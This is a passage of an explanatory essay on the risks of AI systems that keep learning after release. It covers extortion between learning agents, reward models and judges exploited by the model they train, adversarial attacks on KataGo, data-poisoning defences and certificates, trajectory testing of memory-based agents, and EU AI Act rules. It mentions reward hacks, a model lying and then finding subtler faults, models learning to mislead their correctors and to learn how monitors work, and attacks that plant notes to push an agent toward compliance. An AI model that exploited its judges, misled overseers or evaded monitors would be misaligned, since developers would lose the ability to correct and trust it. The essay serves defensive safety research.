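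Freezing the weights does not fully protect an agent that adapts within a conversation or game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed this with small recurrent networks in a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. They first trained an agent against many random strategies, which taught it to infer its opponent's strategy from the moves so far and respond to it. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, scoring about 0.9 per round with one training method and 1.25 with another, so only the second method beat mutual cooperation.

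When Weis and colleagues let two such extortioners train against each other, each rewarded the other for cooperating more, and both moved towards cooperation. Two fixed extortioners would have kept defecting against each other. With the more aggressive training method, cooperation sometimes collapsed again. Agents also learned to cooperate if they trained from the start against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners. They defected if they met only other learners or if the researchers told them whom they were facing. These networks were tiny compared with language models, which also adapt to their context but may not respond to extortion the same way.

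### Judges that learn from the model they score

A weaker learner can also be part of another system's training. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, or with another language model acting as a judge. The judge may be smaller than the model it scores, and developers may retrain it on that model's latest answers.

The AI safety organisation FAR.AI warned about such arrangements in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It distinguishes the main system, which will eventually act in the world, from helper systems that train or check it. If a helper supplies the reward, training searches for and reinforces any kind of answer the helper overrates, even if the main system doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

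FAR.AI rated the risk as high for reward models and for most schemes in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. It rated the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, where the main system only copies examples, and for tools that inspect a system without training it. If developers use an inspection tool's results to decide which training runs to stop or change, they still select to some degree for systems that the tool misjudges. The ratings were subjective, but experiments had given FAR.AI reason to think that strong systems have exploitable weaknesses. Its researchers had trained an attacker that won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

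KataGo was frozen during these games, as was GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split. One could argue that a judge that keeps learning would do better, because when the main model finds a kind of answer that the judge overrates, people can label some examples correctly, and retraining the judge on them corrects the error.

FAR.AI accepts that such feedback helps, but sees a significant risk that the main system will find exploits faster than people can correct them. Suppose, for illustration, that noticing an exploit and correcting the judge takes people as long as 100 training updates. If the main system takes 300 updates to find each new exploit, it spends a quarter of its training being rewarded for one. If a more capable system takes only 20, the share rises to five-sixths. Retraining would still eventually fix the judge if it had few weaknesses, but in the midpoint attack on the threshold learner,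 every correction left room for another mistake. The main system may also learn to mislead the people who provide the corrections.

Retraining also allows the main model to influence the judge through its answers. If every answer comes with a long, confident explanation, the judge has no labelled examples of answers without one, and its scores for those answers may drift without anyone noticing.

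Ordinary training gives the model no direct reward for causing this, because the current judge scores each answer separately. M-FOS learned to shape its opponents because its reward covered many of their updates. A developer would create a similar incentive by training a model over several versions of its judge, or by keeping whichever model scored best after several versions. The population-based training that led learners to change their own data used this kind of selection.

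Repairs have had mixed results. Cursor fixed both of Composer's reward hacks. Williams and colleagues tried a filter that stopped their model's lies, but a subtler fault replaced them. Neither case involved a judge that was retrained repeatedly on an improving model's answers, so neither tested whether the judge or the model learns faster.

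## Limiting what data can do to the learner

Freezing a model after testing would block most of the attacks described so far, because user data can't poison weights that don't change. But it would also leave every mistake in place until the next release, and an attacker who finds one could exploit it repeatedly until then.

### What freezing costs

The Go program KataGo is the best-studied example. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a fixed copy of it. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker needed only 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. After the researchers forbade early passing, a second attacker learned to capture a large ring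 of KataGo's stones. It won 72 per cent of games against the original program even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Amateurs can beat both attackers, but human experts have used the ring trick to beat several top programs.

KataGo's developer later added positions from this attack to the training data. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained program never lost to the old attacker. But when they trained the attacker further, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence had used, it won 92 per cent of its games. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo usually learned to beat each attacker more than 95 per cent of the time. But the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games against the final KataGo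 when KataGo searched heavily, and a separately trained attacker won 81 per cent when KataGo searched less.

These rounds resemble slow continual learning. Updating blocked each known exploit, which a frozen program can't do, but it didn't fix the underlying weakness. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and a human player would find them all equally easy to stop. Frequent updates may therefore do more to increase the computing an attacker needs than to end the attacks. The separately trained attacker needed about 500 days of computing on one graphics chip to win 60 per cent of games at a moderate level of search. Finding a similar exploit from the same starting point within five hours would take about 2,400 such chips.

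Randomising a frozen model's answers doesn't help much either, because, as Goodfellow points out, an attacker can look for an input that gets a wrong answer more than half the time and keep sending it. Goodfellow also describes defences that change during use. The simplest remembers every input and refuses to classify it a second time. This stops the attacker from repeating a mistake, but it would also refuse to classify the second copy of a legitimate newsletter sent to two people. An attacker with a copy of the model can still evade this defence by collecting thousands of different inputs that the model gets wrong in advance.

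The world also changes after a model is frozen. *Position* describes a cycle in which a fixed system gets worse until people notice and retrain it, then starts to get worse again. In a simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed controller eventually failed, while one that kept learning continued to work. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that learns from each match between a driver and a rider, and it brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

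*Position* responds to safety concerns by arguing that fixed systems also become unsafe as conditions change. This is a good argument where the changes come from rust or shifting demand. But it applies only where developers can trust the system's feedback, as *Position* states, and they can't in a hostile environment.

### Keeping the model close to the tested version

Drift is the distance between the current model and the version that developers tested at release. For a learner that takes gradient steps,

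θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η g(t)

where η is the step size and g(t) is the gradient from the latest data. Developers can cap the gradient's length by clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than some limit G. Each step then moves the model by at most ηG. With η = 0.01 and G = 1, an attacker who controls 10,000 steps can produce a drift of 100.

Smaller steps slow the attack. With η = 0.001, the same 10,000 steps produce a drift of at most 10, but learning from honest data is also ten times slower. An attacker can still reach a drift of 100 by continuing for 100,000 steps.

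Regular resets limit how far the model can drift. If the developer restores the released model after every 200 steps, drift with the original step size never exceeds 2. Each reset also erases everything useful the system has learned, and an attacker who needs fewer than 200 steps can start again afterward.

A pull towards the released model also imposes a fixed limit, without the sudden losses:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η [g(t) + λ(θ(t) − θ(0))]

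Here λ is the strength of the pull. If D(t) is the drift after t steps and ηλ is at most 1, then

D(t+1) ≤ (1 − ηλ) D(t) + ηG

The pull removes a fixed share of the existing drift at every step, while the attacker adds at most ηG. These amounts balance at a drift of G/λ, so the model can never go beyond that distance. With λ = 0.5, the limit is 2:

| Hostile steps | Maximum drift without a pull | Maximum drift with a pull of 0.5 |
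|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.00 |

The pull hardly helps against a short attack. The step size affects how soon the model reaches the limit set by the pull, but not the limit itself. If only one step in 20 is hostile and the honest gradients cancel out, the average shift is at most a twentieth of that limit, or 0.1.

The pull toward the released version also limits honest improvements. Suppose good data would move the model 1.5 away from that version, and the gradient equals the remaining distance. The model stops at 1, where the remaining 0.5 balances the pull. The limit on total drift depends on the developer keeping θ(0) fixed. If every new checkpoint becomes the reference point, ten checkpoints can produce a drift of 20.

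### Small drift and large changes in behaviour

A limit on drift is useful only if similar weights lead to similar behaviour, and often they don't. Suppose a program scores each input as a weighted sum of a million features. If an attacker raises every weight by 0.001, the drift, measured as Euclidean distance, is only 1, but the score of an input whose features all equal 1 rises by 1,000. Small changes can also compound across layers. If each of 50 layers amplifies a signal by 5 per cent more than before, the final signal is about 11 times as strong.

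A large change to the weights can also leave a network's behavior unchanged. In many networks, a developer can double the weights in one layer and halve those in the next without changing any output.

In the experiments on test-time training, a single step weakened one model's refusals. A refusal may depend on a narrow difference between two probabilities, and a distance averaged over billions of weights doesn't show how narrow that difference is.

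Developers can limit changes in behaviour directly. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compares ways to fine-tune three language models when half of the training data is poisoned. Most defences based on regularization let harmful answers rise well above the safety-trained model's level, while a constraint on the harmful answers themselves kept them at or close to it. But developers can measure harmful answers only on a chosen set of prompts, so this constraint may miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

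### Limiting each contributor

Limiting how many ratings each user can contribute makes large attacks harder. In the experiments with invented facts about the wag, one simulated attacker contributed 200 rated answers. With a limit of five ratings per account, the attacker would need 40 accounts. Goodfellow also suggests limiting how many questions each user can ask, since most legitimate users need few. This gives the developer more time to correct a mistake before an attacker finds it. Both limits fail if accounts are easy to create, and the limit on ratings also discards data from the most active honest users.

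Robust aggregation combines contributions so that extreme ones have limited effect. If 10 per cent of reports are fake and all of them are very high, the median moves only to about the 56th percentile of the honest reports. At 40 per cent, it moves to about the 83rd. Robust aggregation also limits the influence of honest minorities. For example, a median trip time may not reflect lorry drivers' journeys because most vehicles on the road are cars.

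Filters remove suspicious examples before or during training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studied attackers who slightly alter training images so that their gradients resemble the gradient of a target image. Only some of the altered images had gradients close enough to the target's to help the attack, and these images ended up isolated from others of their class. Dropping isolated examples therefore removed the effective poison. The argument depends on the alterations being small, but someone who writes feedback or web pages from scratch isn't limited to small changes. Filtering out isolated examples may also remove rare but honest ones.

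Another approach limits how much information passes from the data to the model. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) replaces gradients with comparisons. If each comparison has two possible results, 20 of them can lead to at most about a million different final models, whatever the data contain. This limit makes it harder for the model to fit the details of individual examples, but the method needs many comparisons to learn anything complicated.

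Provenance checks record where data came from, so a developer can exclude an untrusted source or later remove everything it supplied. They work best when the source of the data is a good guide to its quality. But a trusted employee may paste a hostile web page into a chat, and a signed record from the delivery firm's van would show that the trip took an hour, but not that the driver went slowly on purpose. Strict checks also exclude new users, who may have experience the model lacks.

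### Tests and rollback

A release gate, such as the one Jackson and colleagues describe at Cursor, tests every new checkpoint before users receive it. It can stop only the faults its tests measure. GPT-4o's flattery got through at OpenAI because the tests didn't measure it.

Small declines can also add up if a gate compares each checkpoint only with the previous one. If the gate accepts drops of up to 0.2 percentage points as noise and there is a release every five hours, accuracy could fall by almost 7 points in a week without any checkpoint failing the test. Comparing each checkpoint with the original release as well would catch this. The gate adds a delay and uses computation, and it can't easily protect a system that updates in the middle of a conversation. An attacker may also spoil every checkpoint to prevent any release.

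Rollback restores an earlier version of the model after something has gone wrong, so it can limit how long the harm lasts only once somebody notices. If the system saves a checkpoint every five hours, a fault that goes unnoticed for ten days affects 48 checkpoints. The developer must then discard ten days of good updates or retrain without the bad data. Data collected from users of the faulty model may need checking too, because its answers influenced their reactions. *Position* recommends keeping a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly.

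Dividing the data can reduce the computation needed for repairs. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SISA, in which the developer trains separate models on separate parts of the data, called shards. If one example turns out to be bad, only the model that used it needs retraining. But each model learns from less data and may perform worse.

### Delay and unpredictability

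Developers can delay training on feedback. If they hold ratings for a week, they have time to find fake accounts before ratings from those accounts affect the weights. But honest corrections also take a week to have any effect.

Unpredictable updates make it harder to plan an attack. Goodfellow hopes that a model could change so unpredictably that someone who once had a full copy would soon lose track of it. This protection would probably be limited, since Su and colleagues' attacker could track a changing classifier from its answers, and some attacks on mean-based learners work even if the attacker doesn't know the exact algorithm.

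Training on a random tenth of the data also leaves the attacker's share unchanged. Having people inspect a random sample is more useful. If they check 1 per cent of all examples, they have an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one of an attacker's 200 poisoned examples. They still have to recognise it as poison, and a service that receives a million examples a day would have to pay for 10,000 checks a day.

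### Certified bounds

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack of a given size can change a result by more than a stated amount. If the navigation app rejects trips longer than 60 minutes, for example, nobody can raise its estimate faster than the delivery firm did with its three vans. The developer can therefore certify that two hostile trips won't trigger a diversion, but can't certify the same for three.

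Abstract Gradient Training does something similar for neural networks. It tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every weight and widens these ranges at each step to cover anything the attacker could have done. Clipping limits how much any one example can contribute to the gradient. If each example's contribution is clipped to between -1 and 1 for each weight, replacing ten examples in a batch of 1,000 directly changes the average gradient for each weight by at most 0.02. The method also accounts for how the gradients of clean examples change once the weights have moved. It then checks whether any weights within the ranges could change a particular prediction, so the certificate covers the model's predictions as well as how far its weights can move.

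Training this way usually takes less than twice as long, but the ranges can become too wide to be useful. This is because the method assumes the worst case for every weight at once, although no single set of poisoned examples could produce all of these worst cases. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) found that the ranges became wider with larger networks and higher learning rates. In its test on eye scans, which fine-tuned only the last part of a small network, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original model when about 600 of the 6,000 examples in a batch could have wrong labels.

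*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this looseness by describing the whole training process as one optimisation problem. Its solution gives the worst possible attack and the exact damage it does. With 100 training points, however, the method could prove the exact answer within an hour only when at most five labels were flipped. For more flips, it still gave a valid bound, though not necessarily an exact one.

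Both methods certify training with a fixed starting model and a fixed order of examples. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider a continuing stream instead. Their attacker sees the model after every update and chooses the next poisoned point accordingly. They look for a function h of the model's weights and prove that

average loss ≤ max over θ and z of [loss(θ) + E[h(θ′)] − h(θ)]

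where z is the attacker's point, θ′ is the model after the next update, and E averages over whether that update uses the attacker's point or an honest one. Over a long period the changes in h cancel out, so the average of the bracket equals the average loss and can't exceed the bracket's maximum. The learner's regularization pulls the weights towards zero, which keeps them within a fixed distance by the same arithmetic as the pull above.

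Bose and colleagues used the certificates to choose the step size and regularization strength, testing them first on other classification tasks. The attacks they tried always did less damage than the certificate's limit, and poor settings left the learner much more vulnerable.

For language models, the best results come from voting. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 shards and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each. The copies then voted on which tool to call. Changing one example affects only one copy, so it can at most move one vote from the winner to a rival, cutting the lead by two. An answer is safe against k changed examples if it leads by at least 2k + 1 votes. For instance, an answer that wins by 400 votes to 60 is safe against 169 changed examples.

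For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. But the system chose the right tool only 67 per cent of the time, and a certificate can also apply to a wrong choice. Running all the copies in turn on one graphics chip increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds.

Longer answers are harder to certify because the copies may word them differently. When Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies on people's preferences between answers, the best method guaranteed about the first eight tokens of an answer if one training example was changed, but on average only about one token if nine were changed. Voting helped more in practice than these guarantees suggest. With 10 per cent of the preference data poisoned, far more than any certificate covered, it reduced an attack's success rate from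 49 to 6 per cent in the worst case tested.

| Method | Models covered | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges for every weight | Small networks, or the last layers of medium-sized ones | Up to 10 per cent of a batch |
| Exact worst case | One linear layer, 80 to 320 training points | Up to 5 flipped labels out of 100, or limited changes to 50 labels out of 320 |
| Adaptive attacker in a stream | Linear classifiers and a linear reward model | 1 to 5 per cent of the stream |
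| Voting on tool calls | 500 copies of a model with 1 billion weights | 249 changed examples out of 50,000 for the median request |
| Voting on answers | 20 copies of models with 1 to 4 billion weights | Up to 9 changed preference examples |

None of these certificates covers a large language model that keeps retraining on its users. They also treat the honest data as fixed, a weakness they share with ordinary regret. If a poisoned answer changes what honest users do next, the attack affects more examples than the attacker supplied, and the proof no longer applies.

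### Combining defences

When nobody is trying to steer the learner through its data, as with readings from a factory sensor, most of these limits only slow down useful learning. A release gate and a saved earlier version are usually enough to handle an update that goes wrong by accident.

Caps and provenance checks also do little in a reactive environment, because the misleading feedback comes from ordinary users acting in good faith. Slower updates can stop the estimates from swinging back and forth, and regularization can keep a feedback loop from growing. Developers need to find out which changes the model causes. Lyft did this by alternating between its old and new systems and comparing the results before releasing the new one worldwide.

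The defences work better against hostile users when combined. If a cap per account limits an attacker to 5 per cent of the updates, clipping and the pull can hold the average shift to the 0.1 calculated above. If that shift still changes an important behaviour, a release gate may catch the change, and provenance records make it easier to remove the data that caused it. A shared memory needs stricter control over who can write to it, because nothing there dilutes a false note.

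A strategic party can stay within all these limits while supplying only true data. The delivery firm needs only three slow trips, and a cap of one trip per vehicle wouldn't stop it from using three vans. Using the median of the last 20 trips would stop this, but a real traffic jam would then take about ten trips to register. When the learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions, an algorithm with low swap regret also limits what the other side can gain by planning around it.

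Fast updates help stop repeated exploits, but updating slowly is safer against most of the other dangers. A developer can partly meet both needs by keeping urgent corrections outside the weights, which can then change slowly, after delays and tests. A rule that blocks a known exploit can take effect within minutes, and an employee can read it and delete it if it is wrong. Only trusted staff should be able to add such rules, since an attacker's rule would take effect just as quickly.

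## Testing a system that will change after the test

A test before release certifies only the starting version, θ(0), but it also gives some information about later versions if there is a limit on how fast behaviour can change. Suppose CodeBot refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests at release, the developer will accept no less than 97 per cent, and learning can lower the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points a day. The test result then holds for 20 days, which is its validity horizon. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants regulation to include validity horizons, but concedes that mature methods for calculating them don't yet exist.

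If testers repeatedly test the live system, it may learn to pass the tests without becoming any safer. They can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, but the copy may still behave unusually well if the system had already learned to recognise formal, systematic questions.

### Losing the last-mover advantage

Developers normally teach a model what to refuse near the end of its training and then freeze its weights, so no later training can weaken the refusals. A system that keeps learning after release loses this protection. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns of serious consequences for research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) that assumes frozen weights.

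A system that keeps updating after deployment is harder to audit than a frozen model. Automated tools can put a frozen model through thousands of scenarios before release, but an assistant that has worked at a company for months answers partly from the notes it has stored there. A tester can invent notes of the same length, but real notes come from long chains of events. For example, the assistant makes a mistake in March, an employee corrects it, and the assistant consults that correction in every later task. Such chains are hard to invent, and building one for each audit takes a lot of work.

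Filtering the training data also loses some of its value when a model keeps learning after deployment. A developer may remove dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, from the original training text. A frozen model can learn only as much of that material as fits into one conversation, while a model that keeps learning can collect it over many sessions. The updating model could also learn how the developer's monitors work. These risks are easier to control if the system stores what it learns as text, because the developer can filter the saved notes instead of judging everything the system read.

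Developers can repeat some safety training after release, for instance with every update. Other parties also change the model between these rounds of training, so the result depends on who changes it more.

### Simulated histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the learning process itself. An evaluator puts copies of the system into a sandbox, a closed test environment, and gives each copy a long simulated history. At regular intervals the evaluator pauses learning, measures the copy's abilities and tendencies, and then resumes learning. Some copies of CodeBot might work with security researchers, some with impatient beginners and some with attackers. Testing a thousand copies weekly for six simulated months would take 26,000 rounds of tests, so each round would have to be short.

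Even if none of 1,000 independent simulated histories ends badly, the true share of bad endings could be as high as 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or 3,000 among a million users. This calculation also assumes that the simulated histories come from the same distribution as the real ones, and that assumption fails when the environment responds to the learner.

The second part of the proposal is forecasting. Each simulated history supplies examples of a system's state, the experiences that followed, and the behaviour measured afterwards. Developers can use these examples to train a monitor that predicts behaviour from the state and the experiences. After release, the monitor would follow individual copies of the system and warn the developer before one went wrong. It should also give an uncertainty estimate with its predictions, and raise an alarm when a copy becomes hard to predict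 or someone seems to be steering it. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one early example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context. Their own paper contains no experiments.

A sandbox can't simply replay old conversations, because the recorded users were replying to the old model. Once the new model responds differently, the rest of the recording no longer fits. Evaluators need simulated users who react to the new model's responses. To test agents that choose their own next task, they need to simulate a whole workplace.

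*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, has the same problem. A program that only predicts traffic can be checked against recordings, but a planner's moves change what other cars do. A planner may do well when checked against a recording but badly when the simulation carries out its plans.

Simulated users can also react differently from real ones, which changes what the model learns. Many people liked GPT-4o's flattery, and a simulated user who disliked it would have trained the model to flatter less. This error grows over a long series of updates, because each wrong reaction affects the next version of the model.

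### Small differences that grow

Forecasting works only if similar systems with similar experiences end up behaving similarly. Weather forecasters know the equations well, but small errors in today's measurements ruin a forecast for next month. Pacchiardi and colleagues think continual learners could have the same problem.

Here is a toy example. Let p be the share of borderline requests that a system refuses, and suppose the system overcorrects, so that users' complaints about too many or too few refusals change p at each update to

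4p(1 − p)

Two copies start with almost the same rate:

| Updates | Copy A refuses (%) | Copy B refuses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.1 |
| 2 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 71.9 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 62.0 |

The rule is deterministic, and the tester knows it exactly. But a small difference in p doubles at each update on average, so measuring p a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten updates.

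Other rules make differences shrink. If two copies of the navigation app start at 20 and 21 minutes and receive the same trips, the gap between them falls by a tenth with each trip and is below 0.1 minutes after 22 trips. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend designing learners with such contractive rules. They also suggest limiting how much a system can learn before its next test and adding a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor can no longer track the system.

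Contractive rules make a learner easier to forecast, which helps testers but also helps anyone trying to steer it. The delivery firm could plan its three slow trips because the app's response was easy to calculate. Developers would therefore need to combine predictability with limits on what any one party can make the system learn.

### More than one end state

A system may also settle into different habits depending on its early experiences. Suppose an agent keeps notes on how it handled borderline requests. For each new request it looks up three notes at random and does what most of them did, and each batch of new notes replaces the old batch. If a share p of the notes record refusals, the next share will on average be

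3p² − 2p³

| Batch | Starting at 60% refusals | Starting at 40% refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 65 | 35 |
| 2 | 72 | 28 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 97 | 3 |

The agent ends up refusing nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on whether it starts above or below 50 per cent. A tester whose simulated histories all start near 60 per cent would see every copy become more cautious and would have no reason to suspect the other outcome.

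An attacker could exploit this. If the agent has 100 notes, 60 of them refusals, adding 50 notes of compliance lowers the share of refusals to 40 per cent. Ordinary use will then continue the shift toward compliance without further action by the attacker.

Both problems are easier to find than to rule out. If two histories that differ only slightly diverge, that proves small differences can grow, and a single unexpected ending proves the system has more than one end state. But testing many histories without finding either problem cannot prove that the untested ones are free of them.

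Attackers look for histories that testers did not try. Suppose only one sequence of ten messages, with four choices for each, leads to a bad end state. There are about a million possible sequences, so 1,000 random histories have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including that one. But if each correct message moves the system measurably closer to the bad state, an attacker with a copy of the system can find the messages one at a time in at most 40 trials. Testers can search the same way, and Pacchiardi and colleagues include such stress tests in their plan, but testers have to find every dangerous sequence because an attacker can use any that they miss.

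### Trajectories measured in 2026

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) have come closest so far to a full trajectory test, in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They studied office assistants that store memories of ordinary work, with no attacker involved. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice keeps notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and months later copies them into a reply to another diabetic patient.

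The researchers first let an agent handle one real mailbox of 1,867 emails from the energy company Enron. The agent's total number of violations rose over time, but so did the total for an agent with no memory, because Enron was heading for collapse and its emails were becoming more sensitive. Without that comparison, the increase would have looked like an effect of memory.

After every 200 interactions, the researchers took a snapshot of the agent's memory and tested the agent with it on the same 40 requests, without letting the agent save anything. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without its memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored there.

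Violations generally became more common as memories accumulated. In two simulated offices with about 4,000 interactions each, the violation rate rose to roughly 30 to 50 per cent for memory designs that search widely through old records. For a design that favours recent records, the rate stayed flat, often between 10 and 20 per cent. These rates overstate the danger in ordinary use because the researchers chose requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose.

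Summaries also caused errors. An assistant read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, stored the amounts as a range, and then promised a third employee £20,000.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also shuffled the order of the interactions. The upward trend remained, although one design that arranges memories in a tree had far fewer violations after a full shuffle. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting because it suggests that the average outcome depends more on what an agent has stored than on the exact order. Individual copies could still differ greatly.

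The same study included a monitor that checks the retrieved memories before the agent answers. It caught 97 per cent of violations in the medical office and 98 per cent in the other office, a university registrar's. Its overall scores imply that around half of its warnings were false alarms.

Coding agents that keep their memory in plain files also became less safe as researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes. The agents exposed passwords and keys more often in all seven combinations of model and software tested. GPT-5.4 did so in 2 of 20 tests (10 per cent) on one platform and 6 of 20 (30 per cent) on another, a difference of four cases.

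Other work measures parts of a trajectory. *DriftGuard* (2026) scores a stored memory by comparing an agent's next action and final outcome with and without it. ContinualDrive compares each updated version of a driving planner with the one originally deployed, counts the cases that got worse, and repeats the training to separate the effect of update order from chance.

Forecasting has been tried mainly on shorter sequences. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor that estimates whether an agent will break a safety rule within its next few steps, based on the data the agent has read and the tools it has used. In 72 test runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised 4 false alarms in the other 34.

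The type of task explains most of this success. Across all 357 runs, 180 of the 200 that involved communication or data handling ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 that involved system administration or debugging. A rule that flagged every communication or data-handling task would have caught 97 per cent of violations with a false alarm rate of 12 per cent, about the same as the monitor. The agent's model also didn't learn from one task to the next, so these results are little evidence about forecasting a system that does.

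### Are simpler checks enough?

Developers can filter a system's outputs however the system came to produce them, which is one objection to trajectory testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that filters remain useful for clearly harmful content, but point out that developers calibrate them on the released version. A filter may miss new kinds of failure that appear later, or block answers that the system has since learned to get right. It also works with limited context, so a reply about diabetes treatment looks normal unless the filter has information about whose records it came from.

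A second objection is that updates usually arrive in batches, so developers can test each new version as they always have. This works for systems like Composer as long as the tests are quick. With a release every five hours, about 67 newer versions would come out during a two-week audit. Testing each version works much less well for personal memories, because a service with a million users has a million differently trained assistants, and nobody can retest each one after every conversation. Even with a single model, the timing of tests matters, because a network can lose an old skill when it begins a new task and recover it before the task ends.

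The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that testers could instead check the features inside a network that produce refusals. If researchers had identified 50 such features, a program could inspect them after every update. But current methods for finding these features assume a fixed network and can't reliably track them as the network changes.

### Rules on changes after release

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the law's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but for systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, at the first assessment, and described in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the first assessment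 must have covered those changes.

How this applies to poisoning is unclear. The provider chooses the update rule U, but outsiders supply the data z(t). If describing U is enough, the exception covers any change an attacker causes through U. If the provider must also set limits on the resulting behaviour, a system that exceeds them needs a new assessment. The second reading fits the recital better, since nobody can assess in advance every change that unknown data might cause.

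The EU AI Act also requires developers of such systems to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It relies on providers to monitor their systems for problems that appear after release and to report serious incidents.

These rules don't apply yet. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported a political agreement to delay them until late 2027 or 2028. The EU adopted the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in July 2026, citing late technical standards as one reason.

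CERRE describes a case that the exception handles badly. A hospital uses one program to estimate patients' surgical risk and another to raise an alarm when they deteriorate. The first program's score sets the alarm's sensitivity. The first program's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so no new assessment is needed. The scores now mean something different, and the alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it. A provider can also describe its future changes broadly at the start, so fewer of them need assessment later.

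General-purpose systems such as chatbots usually have no conformity assessment to compare later versions with. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of Commission guidance, any further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The amount of computation is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes, since a single training step on one prompt weakened some models' refusals. The EU's Joint Research Centre has examined comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions instead.

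According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models requires a full risk review before release or a significant update. A model that changes slightly every few hours might never have an update that looks significant.

Developers' own policies also provide for repeated tests. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covered three developers, found that they typically planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, includes monitoring after release and updates to the model's safety report. Each test measures the system only at the time of the test, so how much repeated tests reveal about a system that keeps learning depends on how much it can change between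 them.
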